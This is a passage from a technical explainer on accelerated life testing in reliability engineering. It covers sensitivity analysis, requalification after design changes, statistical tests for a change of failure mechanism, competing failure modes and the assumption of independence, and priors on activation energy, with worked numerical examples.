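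Evans also recommended sensitivity analysis, which means changing an uncertain assumption and seeing how much the answer changes. Escobar and Meeker give an example from fatigue tests on springs. They used tests at larger compressions to estimate the number of cycles by which 10% of springs would fail when compressed by 20 mils (thousandths of an inch). The estimate was 900 million cycles if log life decreased linearly with log compression, as in the inverse power law, and 84 million if it decreased linearly with compression itself. The test data favoured the first model but did not rule out the second. The engineers also favoured the first because of their experience with the same failure mode in similar materials.

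Engineers can shorten the extrapolation by testing at a lower stress, either for longer or with more units so that enough of them fail. They can also combine two moderate stresses. If heat and voltage each speed up failure by a factor of 8 and do not interact, together they give an acceleration factor of 64 without pushing either to an extreme. But that factor applies only to mechanisms that respond to both stresses, and engineers have to model the effect of each one correctly.

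### Keeping some units near use conditions

Escobar and Meeker note that a life test typically gives no useful information about errors in the model at stresses close to use conditions. The remedy is to leave some units running after the main test ends, at a stress slightly above use conditions so that they age faster than the units customers have. A chip meant for 55 °C ages about three times as fast at 70 °C if its activation energy is 0.7 eV, so two years at 70 °C age it as much as about six years of service.

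This is slow and ties up equipment for years, and a small group can reveal only large errors. If a model predicts almost no failures in the equivalent of five years but 10% of the product will in fact fail by then, a group of 30 units has a 96% chance of showing at least one failure. If the true figure is 1%, the chance is only 26%, although 1% would be a serious problem for a manufacturer that had sold a million units. General Electric's compressor problem was one of the larger errors, so the company might have found the fault before more than a million compressors were in service if it had kept test units running after the first year.

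Engineers can learn more from the same units by measuring how they deteriorate. The National Research Council points out that components tested close to normal conditions may degrade measurably instead of failing. The rubber seal from the previous section had a predicted life of 60 years and a true life of 10. If its elongation declined steadily, after one year it would have fallen 10% of the way to the failure point, instead of the predicted 1.7%. Engineers could detect the error nine years before the seal failed if their measurements were precise enough. Some products, however, show no decline before they break.

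Products in use provide another check, and they undergo stresses that laboratory tests may have left out. Semiconductor Engineering's *Rethinking Chip Reliability For Harsh Conditions* reports that cars can already monitor their chips for signs of trouble over the vehicle's data network, and that some companies are starting to requalify chips after installation. For military equipment, the National Research Council recommends a database that combines contractor tests, government tests and field records, including the equipment's operating conditions. Engineers could then compare each acceleration model's predictions with what happened in the field, but if they relied on field data alone, customers would discover the failures first.

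### Testing again after a design change

Evidence about a failure mechanism applies only to the design that was tested. If a manufacturer replaces gold wires with copper, the bond between wire and pad joins a different pair of metals, and the old activation energy for voiding may no longer apply.

JEDEC lists changes that typically require requalification, including a new bond wire material or diameter, a new insulating material, a different chip thickness and a new factory. A reduction of more than 20% in the size of the smallest features counts as a new process. Such a reduction can speed up electromigration. If a metal line becomes 20% narrower and 20% thinner but carries the same current, the current density rises by a factor of 1.56. With an exponent of 2 in Black's equation, the line's life falls by a factor of 2.4, even though the material and temperature are the same.

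When a change applies to many products, JEDEC recommends that engineers identify the structures it affects, list the failure mechanisms that could arise there, and choose tests for each one. If devices fail, the manufacturer has to find the root cause and show that the correction works. Some changes may not need requalification, such as a move to an already qualified factory that hasn't been idle for more than three years.

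JEDEC does not prescribe a single activation energy. It notes that the standard operating test would represent nine years of use at 0.7 eV but only 1.4 years at 0.4 eV. When an application needs a longer life than the test can show, JEDEC directs manufacturers to test each wear-out mechanism separately. They do not have to repeat those tests for every new device, so they need to be sure that the earlier results still apply.

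A requalification can also be small. JEDEC accepts one production lot instead of three for a redesigned product in a family that has already qualified. If that lot supplies 77 devices and a new mechanism affects 1% of them, there is a 46% chance that the test will end without a failure. ZVEI's *Fact Sheet Compendium*, from the German electrical industry's association, notes that passing an AEC-Q100 test with 77 devices shows, with 90% confidence, only that fewer than about 3% are defective.

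SAE International, the engineering standards body, criticises the "test-to-pass" approach for producing very little knowledge of the relevant failure mechanisms. JEDEC partly addresses this problem. If engineers know or suspect that a changed product has a new failure mechanism, JEDEC advises them to find out first how that mechanism responds to stress, and not to run the standard test as written.

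## Testing the failure data for a change of mechanism

Engineers usually open only some of the failed units, but they can examine the failure times at no extra cost. They can use graphs or formal tests to check whether the shape parameter is the same at every stress level, as pure time scaling requires, and whether log life is linear in the transformed stress. A clear departure from either pattern is a good reason to open more units. Agreement with both is much weaker evidence that the mechanism stayed the same, because data from a typical test can look regular even when the mechanism has changed.

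### Reading a probability plot

To draw a Weibull probability plot, an engineer sorts the failure times at one stress level and pairs each with an estimate of the share of units that had failed by then. With six units, a common choice is 8%, 25%, 42% and so on, in equal steps. Taking logarithms of the survival function twice gives

ln[−ln R(t)] = β ln t − β ln η,

so Weibull lives plotted on these scales fall near a straight line with slope β. Units tested at a higher stress give a second line further to the left. If the acceleration factor (AF) between the two levels is the same for every unit, the lines are parallel and the horizontal gap between them is ln AF. On a lognormal plot the slope is 1/σ, and the lines should again be parallel.

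ReliaSoft's *Additional Tools* gives an example with 17 failures at 406, 416 and 426 K (about 133, 143 and 153 °C). The last two columns show the results of fitting a separate Weibull distribution to the data at each temperature.

| Temperature | Failure times (hours) | Shape β | Scale η (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 °C | 248, 456, 528, 731, 813 | 3.15 | 623 |
| 143 °C | 164, 176, 289, 319, 340, 543 | 2.61 | 345 |
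| 153 °C | 92, 105, 155, 184, 219, 235 | 3.56 | 184 |

ReliaSoft judges the plotted lines "fairly parallel", although the steepest slope is 36% greater than the shallowest. With so few points, a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

A bend in the Weibull plot for a single stress level can show that the failures have mixed causes. Suppose a random fault with β = 1 and η = 20,000 hours competes with wear-out that has β = 4 and η = 5,000 hours. Most early failures come from the random fault, so the plot starts with a slope close to 1. The two causes contribute equally at about 3,150 hours, when 27% of units have failed, and by 5,000 hours the slope is 3.4. If engineers stopped the test with only 5% of units failed, they would see a nearly straight line and no sign of wear-out.

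If 5% of the units in a batch have a defect that makes them fail within 500 hours, and the rest wear out after several thousand, the Weibull plot climbs to about 5%, flattens, and climbs again. Lognormal lives also flatten on a Weibull plot, so the engineer may have chosen the wrong distribution rather than found a second mechanism.

### Comparing activation energies between levels

A second check is to calculate the activation energy separately for each adjacent pair of temperatures:

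Ea = k ln(life at T₁/life at T₂) / (1/T₁ − 1/T₂).

With failure data from at least three temperatures, the activation energy can be estimated separately between each adjacent pair. If one mechanism with one activation energy causes all the failures, these estimates should agree apart from sampling error. In the ReliaSoft example, the fitted scales give 0.86 eV between 133 and 143 °C and 0.96 eV between 143 and 153 °C. The Arrhenius model fitted to all the data gives 0.92 eV.

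The agreement provides little reassurance because the check is very imprecise. With a shape near 3 and five or six failures per level, each scale estimate has a standard error of about 15%. The temperatures are only 10 °C apart, so this produces a standard error of about 0.3 eV in each activation energy. The standard error of their difference is larger, about 0.5 eV, because an error in the middle scale estimate raises one activation energy and lowers the other. The two activation energies would have to differ by about 1 eV before an engineer could confidently rule out chance.

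Wider spacing between the test temperatures makes the check more sensitive, but it also pushes the highest temperature closer to the conditions that cause extraneous failures.

### A test for a common shape parameter

A likelihood-ratio test checks numerically whether the lines are parallel, instead of relying on visual judgement. NIST explains that many modelling assumptions are restrictions that reduce the number of parameters in the likelihood. A restricted model can never fit better than the unrestricted one, so the test checks whether it fits so much worse that chance is an unlikely explanation.

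To test for a common shape, the engineer first fits a separate Weibull distribution at each stress level and adds up the maximum log-likelihoods, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on. The engineer then fits all the levels together, with a separate scale for each level but only one shape, to get ℓ_common. The test statistic is

Λ = 2[(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ... + ℓ_m) − ℓ_common].

If the true shapes are equal, Λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, because the restriction replaces m shapes with one. ReliaWiki's *Additional Tools* gives the same rule. In both versions, a level counts only if it has at least two exact failure times.

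For the 17 failures in the example, the calculation is as follows:

| Fit | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 133 °C alone | −33.52 |
| 143 °C alone | −37.28 |
| 153 °C alone | −32.26 |
| Sum of the separate fits | −103.06 |
| One shape (β = 3.01), three scales | −103.30 |

Twice the difference, before rounding, is 0.481, the value ReliaSoft reports. The critical value with two degrees of freedom is 4.61 at the 10% level and 5.99 at the 5% level. If the shapes were equal, chance would produce a larger statistic about 79% of the time, so the data give no evidence that the shapes differ.

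This test lets each temperature keep its own scale, so it does not assume the Arrhenius model. A further likelihood-ratio test can check the model by requiring the three scales to lie on an Arrhenius line. This constraint removes one more parameter. For these data the statistic is about 0.2, far below the 5% critical value of 3.84.

Some analysts skip the test. ReliaSoft's *Appendix B*, for example, fits a shape to ten failures at each of three pressures and, because the shapes are not identical, uses their average. This does little harm here, since maximum likelihood gives shapes of about 4.1, 4.6 and 4.2, and these differences are well within sampling error. If the shapes had been 1, 4 and 8, their average would not have described the groups well.

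Engineers draw too strong a conclusion when the test finds no difference. A statistic below the critical value does not confirm that the shapes are equal, and even equal shapes would not confirm a single mechanism. Yet ReliaSoft's *Likelihood Ratio Test*, a help page for the company's software, tells users that by confirming a common shape, "you confirm that units will fail in the same manner across different stress levels".

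### How often the test misses a difference

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. The power of the common-shape test depends mainly on the number of failures. When every unit at a given stress level has failed, the standard error of the estimated ln β is about 0.78/√n, where n is the number of failures at that level. With six failures, the standard error is about 0.32, so the estimated shape could plausibly be nearly twice the true value or little more than half of it.

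Suppose engineers test two stress levels until ten units have failed at each, leaving no survivors, and that the true shapes differ by a factor of two. The standard error of the difference between the two log shapes is

0.78 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.35.

The true difference is ln 2, or 0.69, which is about 1.99 standard errors. A test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, so the engineers have only about a 51% chance of detecting the true difference. The next table gives approximate probabilities for other cases. They are least accurate for five failures because they rely on a large-sample formula.

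| Failures at each of two levels | Shapes differ by a factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 29% | 61% |
| 10 | 21% | 51% | 88% |
| 20 | 38% | 80% | 99% |
| 50 | 74% | 99% | Over 99% |

A factor of two is enough to matter, as the fuel-pump example showed. Engineers would need nearly 60 failures at each stress level for an 80% chance of detecting a factor of 1.5.

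The ReliaSoft example has only five or six failures at each of three temperatures. If the true shape parameter at 153 °C were twice that at the other two temperatures, the test would detect the difference only about one time in three at the 5% level. The low statistic of 0.481 is therefore compatible with equal shape parameters and with some substantial differences.

Censoring usually makes the shape estimate less precise, because the engineers see less of each distribution for the same number of failures. In simulations reported in *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data*, samples with 25 failures among 58 units gave standard errors of about 18–20% of the true shape in most cases, compared with 16% from the formula for complete samples. With 100 failures among 200 units, the simulations gave about 9% and the formula gives 8%.

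### Tests on degradation measurements

Engineers who measure each unit's deterioration get many observations per unit and do not have to wait for failures. They often model the deterioration as a *Wiener process*, a steady trend plus random fluctuations. After t hours, the change has mean μt and variance vt. The *drift* μ is the average rate of deterioration, and the *diffusion* v measures how quickly the fluctuations accumulate.

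Under pure time scaling, the average change after t hours on test is μ × AF × t, and its variance is v × AF × t, where μ and v are the drift and diffusion under use conditions. Both rise by a factor of AF, so their ratio is the same at every stress level. If the Arrhenius model also holds, the log of the drift plotted against 1/T is a straight line whose slope gives the activation energy.

Most published tests check the drift. *A Test Method for Failure Mechanisms Consistency of Accelerated Degradation Test* (Zheng, Si and colleagues, 2019) derives the relationship that drifts at different stresses should have if the activation energy is constant. It then uses a t-test to compare the drifts in storage data from one type of resistor and to calculate the interval in which the resistor's failure mechanism changed.

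Checking the drift alone can miss a change in the diffusion. Suppose that heat multiplies the drift by 16 but leaves the diffusion unchanged. The average drift could still follow a perfect Arrhenius line, but heat would no longer simply rescale time. For a unit that fails when its deterioration reaches a fixed limit, the standard deviation of life divided by the mean is proportional to the square root of diffusion over drift, √(v/μ). This ratio would be four times as large in use as on test, so engineers who assumed simple rescaling would underestimate the number of early failures.

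*Consistency analysis of degradation mechanism in step-stress accelerated degradation testing* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents a likelihood-ratio test for experiments that expose the same units to a series of rising temperatures. Damage carries over from each step to the next, so the analyst has to convert it into an equivalent time at the new temperature. The model assumes that the rate of deterioration depends only on the current temperature.

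The restricted model has one activation energy for the whole test, while the unrestricted model has a separate rate of deterioration at each temperature. Lu and colleagues tried the method on simulated data for four silicone rubber seals. They based the simulations on an earlier study in which the activation energy changed at about 150 °C. In the table, the activation energies for adjacent temperatures come from the rates estimated with the unrestricted model.

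| Simulated test | Ea, first two temperatures | Ea, last two temperatures | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change: 120, 135 and 150 °C | 0.29 eV | 0.27 eV | 0.154 |
| Change at 150 °C: 120, 135 and 155 °C | 0.29 eV | 0.52 eV | 38.16 |

They compared each statistic with 5.99, the critical value for two degrees of freedom, and reached the right answer both times. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for extra parameters, gave the same answers, but this is weak confirmation because it uses the same log-likelihoods.

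The test appears to have one degree of freedom rather than two, because an Arrhenius line has two constants and constraining three rates to one line removes only one parameter. The critical value should therefore be 3.84. Neither conclusion changes, but using the higher value for two degrees of freedom makes the test more likely to miss a mild change.

The simulated change was also easy to detect. The earlier study estimated the activation energy at temperatures above 150 °C as 77 ± 45 kilojoules per mole, or roughly 0.3 to 1.3 eV, and the simulation used a value near the top of that range. At 155 °C the simulated seals deteriorated about 36% faster than they would have without the change, while the random scatter in the measurements was only about 1%. With the middle value of 77 kilojoules per mole, the increase would have been 18%. The simulation also left out the variation between real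 seals.

When Lu and colleagues fitted a single activation energy to the second set of data, without allowing for the change, they obtained 0.49 eV instead of the 0.28 eV that applied below 150 °C. From their fitted constants, the predicted life at 25 °C would be more than 6,000 times the true life, partly because the wrong model also distorted the estimate of how deterioration slowed with time. In the first test, where the mechanism did not change, the same extrapolation would give about two-thirds of the true life.

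*A failure mechanism consistency test method for accelerated degradation test* (2021) models differences between units before applying the likelihood-ratio test. Earlier tests assumed that all units deteriorate at the same underlying rate. If an engineer measures four seals 20 times each and treats the results as 80 independent observations, one seal that deteriorates unusually fast can look like a change of mechanism. The researchers applied the method to real measurements of carbon-film resistors and O-rings, and used simulated rubber data to compare it with a test that ignores individual differences.

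Degradation data can also let engineers decide earlier whether the mechanism has changed. In *Rapid identification of the consistency of failure mechanism*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2013) applied two conditions to the first measurements from an accelerated test of thick-film resistors. The shape parameter had to be the same at every stress level, and the scale parameters had to differ only by the acceleration factor. Engineers could use such a check to stop an invalid test before spending months on it, although they would miss a mechanism that starts later.

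### Why equal shapes are neither necessary nor sufficient

Maghsoodloo (2014) states in university lecture notes that the shape parameter should change far less than the scale parameter in a valid accelerated test. This follows if higher stress speeds up every unit's failure by the same factor, but that doesn't have to happen, even with a single failure mechanism.

Metal fatigue is the best-known exception. In the superalloy data described earlier, the spread of log lives narrows as the load rises, although growing cracks break the specimens at both high and low loads. One likely explanation is that life becomes more sensitive to small differences between specimens as the load falls. Suppose life is inversely proportional to the fifth power of load at high loads and to the twentieth power at low ones. A specimen 5% stronger than average would then last about 1.3 times as long as average at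 high loads, but 2.7 times as long at low ones.

Escobar and Meeker fitted these data with a Weibull model in which σ, which equals 1/β, depends on the load. For such a model,

ln(life by which a share p has failed) = ln η + σ ln[−ln(1 − p)].

When σ changes with stress, each value of p has its own acceleration factor. Suppose that σ is 0.4 on test and 0.8 in use, and that the scale parameters differ by a factor of 100. The lives by which 1% of units fail then differ by a factor of only 16, because

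100 × exp(−4.60 × 0.4) = 16.

An engineer who rejected every test with unequal shapes would throw out valid fatigue data.

The superalloy model also includes a quadratic curve for log life. Escobar and Meeker elsewhere cite quadratic models from the same textbook section as examples that fit the data well but can give nonsensical results when extrapolated.

Equal shapes can also hide a complete change of mechanism. If two independent mechanisms both produce Weibull lives with shape β, their combined survival function is

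R(t) = exp[−(t/η₁)^β − (t/η₂)^β] = exp[−t^β (η₁^(−β) + η₂^(−β))],

which is another Weibull distribution with the same β. The first mechanism might cause 99% of failures at the highest stress and the second might cause 99% at the lowest. Every probability plot would still be straight and parallel to the others, and the common-shape test would raise no alarm except by chance, however many units the engineers tested.

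### Models in which the shape changes with stress

When engineers expect the Weibull shape parameter to vary under a single failure mechanism, they can include the variation in the model. Wang, Niu and He (2015), in *Accelerated Lifetime Data Analysis with a Nonconstant Shape Parameter*, let both Weibull parameters depend on stress. They corrected the shape estimates for bias, since small samples tend to make them too large, and allowed for the estimates' unequal precision when fitting the acceleration model. They calculated confidence intervals for the early lives by bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on many artificial samples.

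More recent models follow the same idea. In January 2026, *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* modelled the shape as

β = c₀ + c₁/T + c₂ ln V,

with a similar equation for the scale, where V is voltage. The researchers recovered the constants accurately in simulations with 50 combinations of temperature and voltage and at least 25 failures at each, or 1,250 failures in all. Few companies could afford such a test.

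Their example with published failure times is much smaller, with four failures at each of three combinations. They drop one unit from each group to illustrate a censoring scheme, but separate fits to all 12 failure times give these shapes:

| Temperature and voltage | Failure times (hours) | Shape β |
|---|---|---|
| 75 °C, 3 V | 620, 632, 685, 822 | 8.6 |
| 75 °C, 5 V | 380, 416, 460, 596 | 5.8 |
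| 105 °C, 5 V | 146, 216, 332, 400 | 3.1 |

The shape seems to fall steeply as stress rises, but even a range of 2.7 to 1 could be due to chance, because the common-shape test gives a statistic of about 3.3, well below the critical value of 5.99. The equation for β has three constants and only three combinations to fit, so it matches all three estimates exactly, including their errors. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves no way to estimate the uncertainty of the constants.

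Extrapolating these shapes is risky. At 55 °C and 2 V, the equation gives a shape of about 12.8, so the first 1% of units would fail by 70% of the scale parameter, compared with 40% for a common shape of about 5. At 125 °C and 7 V, the equation gives a negative shape, which is impossible. The changing shape makes estimates of early life more optimistic here, whereas it makes them more cautious in the superalloy model. The evidence is also too weak to establish that the shape changes at all.

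*Optimal Accelerated Life Testing Sampling Plan Design with Piecewise Linear Function* (2026) gives each stress level its own Weibull shape and scale and relates the characteristics of log life to stress through connected straight segments. The segments can capture a bend within the tested range that a single line would miss. There are no data below the lowest test level to show where the next bend might be, so an engineer who extends the last segment down to use conditions still assumes that nothing changes in between.

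### What test data can detect

Escobar and Meeker warn that test data reveal only the most serious faults in a model, and typically none near use conditions. Their warning applies to all these checks. For example, if mechanisms A and B in the device from the earlier section both have constant hazard rates, lives follow an exponential distribution at every temperature, so the probability plots are parallel and the common-shape test finds nothing wrong. The activation energy is 0.95 eV between 130 and 150 °C and 0.98 eV between 150 and 170 °C, and engineers would need about 29,000 failures at each of the three temperatures for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Yet the median life extrapolated to 40 °C is 28 times too long.

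Testing a small group of devices at use conditions would probably not expose the error either. If the engineers also kept 30 of these devices at 40 °C for 1,000 hours, there would be a 94% chance that none failed.

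## Estimating reliability when more than one mechanism is at work

When engineers find a second failure mechanism in a test, they have to decide whether it could also occur in use. If it could not, they exclude its failures from the analysis. If it could, they model the two mechanisms separately, extrapolate each to use conditions and combine the results.

### Failures that could not occur in use

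Engineers can remove extraneous failures by leaving out the whole stress level or by treating those failures as censored. For example, the component described earlier had a plastic part that softened at 140 °C. A unit that failed from softening after 300 hours had not yet failed from ageing, so engineers using censoring would record its time to failure from ageing at that temperature as more than 300 hours.

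Censoring keeps more of the data, but it is valid only if the extraneous mechanism did not affect the other one. This condition probably did not hold for the mylar insulation at its highest voltage, because heat that builds up inside insulation can also speed up ordinary ageing, and the temperature before each breakdown was unknown. Leaving out all the data from that voltage, as the analysts did, was safer.

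Dropping a level often loses little information about the mechanism of interest. If times to failure from ageing at 140 °C are lognormal with a median of 820 hours and σ = 0.5, only about 2% of the components would have failed from ageing by 300 hours. The greater loss is that only two temperatures remain, too few to show whether the relationship between life and temperature is curved.

Whichever method they use, the engineers should state how many failures they excluded, what they found inside the failed units and why the same failure cannot happen in use. They can justify the exclusion if, for example, the plastic softens at 135 °C and the product never exceeds 60 °C, but not because the points did not fit the line.

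### Fitting each mechanism separately

If both mechanisms can occur in use, each gets its own life distribution and stress model. A unit that fails from mechanism 1 at age t has also survived mechanism 2 until then, so it contributes f₁(t)R₂(t) to the likelihood. A unit that fails from mechanism 2 contributes R₁(t)f₂(t), and a unit still working contributes R₁(t)R₂(t). Grouping the terms by mechanism gives

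L = L₁ × L₂,

where L₁ contains f₁ for every failure from mechanism 1 and R₁ for every other unit. The analyst can therefore fit mechanism 1 alone, counting failures from mechanism 2 as censored, and then do the reverse. Yang and Wang (2013), in *Study of the characteristics about insulation damage based on the accelerated life*, modelled motor insulation in this way, with three competing modes called turn, phase and ground failures.

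When a mechanism's hazard rate is constant, the estimated rate is the number of failures it caused divided by the hours that all units ran. Han and Kundu tested solar lighting devices for 500 hours at their normal operating temperature of 293 K (20 °C) and then for 100 hours at 353 K. Devices failed because of either the capacitor or the controller. *Bayesian reliability acceptance sampling plan sampling plans under adaptive accelerated type-II censored* (2025) lists three capacitor failures among 35 devices in the first stage and gives a rate of 0.0222 per hundred hours. That is three failures in about 13,500 device-hours, including the hours run by devices whose controllers later failed. The standard error is 0.0127, more than half the estimate, because splitting the failures by cause leaves few for each mechanism.

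In a hypothetical example, a device that will operate at 50 °C can fail from insulation breakdown or corrosion, each with a constant hazard rate. Engineers test it at two temperatures and open every failed unit.

| Test | Devices | Device-hours | Breakdown failures | Corrosion failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours at 130 °C | 80 | 100,000 | 40 | 10 |
| 4,000 hours at 100 °C | 120 | 400,000 | 20 | 16 |

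The breakdown rate is eight times as high at 130 °C as at 100 °C, and the corrosion rate is 2.5 times as high. On the Arrhenius scale the two temperatures are 2.314 per eV apart, so the activation energies are

ln(8)/2.314 = 0.90 eV for breakdown,

ln(2.5)/2.314 = 0.40 eV for corrosion.

The engineers then extrapolate each rate to 50 °C.

| | Breakdown | Corrosion |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million hours at 100 °C | 50 | 40 |
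| AF from 100 °C to 50 °C | 75 | 6.7 |
| Failures per million hours at 50 °C | 0.66 | 5.95 |
| Probability of surviving ten years at 50 °C | 94.4% | 59.4% |

A device has to survive both mechanisms, so its probability of lasting ten years is 0.944 × 0.594 = 0.56, and 44% of devices will fail in that time. Corrosion caused a fifth of the failures at 130 °C, but it will cause 90% of them in use. Engineers who drew one Arrhenius line through the combined rates would get an activation energy of 0.74 eV and predict that only 20% of devices would fail.

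Chip makers use the same method when they know the mechanisms. Renesas applies a separate acceleration factor to each mechanism and adds the resulting failure rates. When the rates are constant, this is equivalent to multiplying the survival probabilities.

### The assumption of independence

Multiplying survival probabilities is correct only if the mechanisms are independent, meaning that the age at which a unit would fail from one gives no information about when it would fail from the other. ReliaSoft's *Competing Failure Modes (CFM) Analysis* requires independence when its software is used for this purpose, but the condition may not hold. *A Model for Censored Reliability Data with Two Dependent Failure Modes* (2022) discusses a device that fails either from accumulated voltage-spike damage or from ordinary wear, and calls it rather simplistic to model the two separately when they may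 be related.

Engineers cannot tell from failure times and causes alone whether failure mechanisms are independent. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, considered an animal exposed to several possible causes of death. Each cause has a potential survival time, the age at which the animal would die if that were the only risk, but an observer sees only the shortest of these times and its cause. Tsiatis proved that however the causes are related, a model with independent causes gives the same probabilities for the observed data. A good fit from an independent model is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent, even in a large sample.

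His example has two causes. The probability that the first potential survival time exceeds t₁ and the second exceeds t₂ is

H(t₁, t₂) = exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂).

The causes are independent only if δ = 0. If the second cause were removed, the probability of surviving to age t would be exp(−0.1t), whatever the value of δ. With both causes present, however, the observed hazard rate from the first is 0.1 + δt. An analyst who assumes independence would calculate a survival probability of exp(−0.1t − δt²/2) for the first cause alone. At t = 10 the results are as follows:

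| δ | True survival, first cause alone | Survival calculated by assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 37% | 13.5% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.2% |

This error does not affect the combined estimate at the tested stress level, because the product of the two incorrect survival functions is still correct. It does make estimates wrong when engineers change the design to remove one mechanism, or when they extrapolate to a stress at which the two mechanisms slow down by different factors.

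Assuming independence makes survival look too low in Tsiatis's example, but it can also make survival look too high. Suppose one device in ten has a leaky seal, which speeds up both breakdown and corrosion. In a hot test, breakdown destroys many of the leaky devices before they can corrode, so the corrosion estimate comes mainly from sound ones. At 50 °C breakdown is slow, so the leaky devices last long enough to corrode, and more devices fail early than the calculation predicts.

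Testing at several stress levels can help in principle. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds once explanatory variables, such as stress, are included, and these cover accelerated failure time models. But engineers would then rely on the form of the acceleration model to detect dependence, and that model is usually already in doubt because a second mechanism has been found.

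Engineers can still calculate bounds on reliability without assuming independence. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, describe bounds that Peterson derived for this problem. In the 130 °C test, 30 of the 80 devices survived 2,000 hours, 10 failed from corrosion and 40 from breakdown. If all 40 had been about to fail from corrosion, only 37.5% of devices would have survived 2,000 hours of corrosion alone. If none of the 40 would have corroded within that time, 87.5% would have survived. The independence assumption narrows this range to a single estimate of 82%.

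Engineers can get better evidence by examining the devices to see whether units that broke down early were also unusually corroded for their age, or whether the same manufacturing defect appears in both kinds of failure. Tsiatis's theorem covers only data on failure times and causes, so it does not rule out using these observations to test independence.

### When nobody recorded the causes

If the failed units are still in storage, the obvious way to identify the cause of failure is to open them, though a random sample may be enough. For a unit whose cause remains unknown, the likelihood contribution is the probability density of failing at age t from either mechanism, f₁(t)R₂(t) + R₁(t)f₂(t). *Accelerated Failure Time Models for Competing Risks in a Cluster Weighted Modelling* (Utkarsh, 2013) applied a related approach, a mixture of failure-time models, to data in which only some observations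 had a recorded time and cause.

With constant hazard rates, the calculation is simple because the proportion of failures from each cause does not change with age. If engineers opened 18 of the 36 units that failed at 100 °C and found corrosion in 8, they would attribute 16 of the 36 failures to corrosion. The sample has to be random, because opening only the first units to fail could give the wrong proportions if one mechanism tended to act earlier.

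When nobody can examine any units, a common shortcut is to use one activation energy for all failures. NEC Electronics' *Failure Rate Prediction* selects an activation energy for each mechanism when failure analysis has established the causes, and sometimes assumes an average for a quick first approximation. As the 20% prediction above shows, an average can greatly overestimate reliability when the mechanism with the low activation energy dominates in use.

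A more cautious analyst would apply the lowest plausible activation energy to every failure. Converting the combined rate at 100 °C with 0.4 eV gives a predicted ten-year failure rate of 68%, well above the 44% obtained from the known causes. This estimate is conservative as long as no mechanism has an activation energy below 0.4 eV.

### Taking the activation energy from earlier work

A serious weakness of the separate fits in the example is that the corrosion estimate rests on only 26 failures at two temperatures. The approximate 95% interval for the corrosion rate at 50 °C extends a factor of seven above and below the estimate, so corrosion alone could destroy anywhere from 7% to 98% of devices in ten years.

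If earlier work on the same mechanism had established an activation energy of 0.4 eV, engineers could use all 26 failures to estimate a single constant. The estimate would be 40%, with a narrower interval of 29% to 53%. But if the true activation energy were 0.3 eV, the estimate would be 59%, and if it were 0.5 eV, the estimate would be 25%, both outside that interval. For a mechanism that caused no failures, engineers can calculate a zero-failure limit using an assumed activation energy, but the limit depends on that assumption in the same way.

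Engineers faced the same choice with the new type of integrated circuit mentioned earlier, whose life they needed to know at 100 °C. According to ReliaSoft's *Arrhenius-Lognormal Model for Interval Data*, which reproduces the results from Meeker and Escobar's textbook, 9 of 50 devices failed at 250 °C and 47 of 50 at 300 °C. The fitted activation energy was 0.83 eV, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.97 eV.

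ReliaSoft's *Arrhenius-Lognormal Model for Interval Data with Activation Energy* repeats the analysis with the activation energy set at 0.8 eV and finds that the confidence interval at 100 °C becomes very narrow. Approximate calculations from the published data show the size of the effect and how the answer changes with the assumed value:

| Activation energy | Median life at 100 °C (million hours) | Approximate 95% interval (million hours) |
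|---|---|---|
| Estimated, 0.83 eV | 5.8 | 1.3 to 25 |
| Given as 0.7 eV | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Given as 0.8 eV | 4.2 | 3.7 to 4.8 |
| Given as 0.9 eV | 12 | 10 to 14 |

The three narrow intervals do not overlap, although all three assumed activation energies are consistent with the test data. Each interval treats the activation energy as known, so it leaves out the remaining uncertainty in that value.

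Engineers can avoid this false precision by giving the activation energy a range instead of a single value. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (2022) notes that engineers often have useful prior information about the activation energy but not about the other parameters. In a Bayesian analysis, they can express this information as a probability distribution and then update it with the test data. A prior centred on 0.8 eV with a standard deviation of 0.05 eV would give an interval of roughly 2 to 11 million hours for the circuit's median life.

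For the circuit data, the test for a common σ gave a statistic of 4.7, above the critical value of 3.84. Separate fits put σ at about 0.87 at 250 °C and 0.46 at 300 °C, so the failures at 300 °C may have come from a different mechanism. If the activation energy is known, engineers can drop the 300 °C data and extrapolate from 250 °C alone. With 0.8 eV, the nine failures at 250 °C imply a median life of about 6.4 million hours at 100 °C, which is longer than the joint fit gives. However, the 1% life falls from about 1.3 million hours to 0.85 million because the estimated spread in lives is larger.

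### Sensitivity analysis

An activation energy is one number, and an engineer can easily try several values. The form of the stress model is harder to vary, but the spring tests described earlier show a way to do it. The analysts replaced the compression x with a Box–Cox transformation,

W = (x^λ − 1)/λ,

which becomes ln x as λ approaches 0 and is equivalent to using x itself when λ = 1. They refitted the model for values of λ from −1 to 2 and plotted the estimated 10% life, with confidence limits, against λ.

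The target was 500 million cycles, which lies between the estimates of 900 million with the logarithm and 84 million with no transformation. If the logarithm of the estimate declines steadily as λ goes from 0 (the logarithm) to 1 (no transformation), the estimate reaches the target at a λ of about 0.25. The test stopped at 5 million cycles, so even the lower estimate is about 17 times as long as any spring had run.

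The data and the engineers' experience both favoured the logarithm (λ = 0), but Escobar and Meeker state that a conservative decision would be to design for λ = 1, and that the springs would not meet the target even under the somewhat optimistic analysis with λ = 0. The estimate of 900 million is above the target of 500 million, so this last judgement makes sense only if they were comparing the target with the lower confidence limit. If so, the choice of model did not affect the decision, because the springs had failed to demonstrate the required life under either model.

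Sensitivity analysis covers only the assumptions that engineers think to vary. Varying λ shows what happens if the relationship between compression and life has a different shape, but not what happens if the springs corrode in service.

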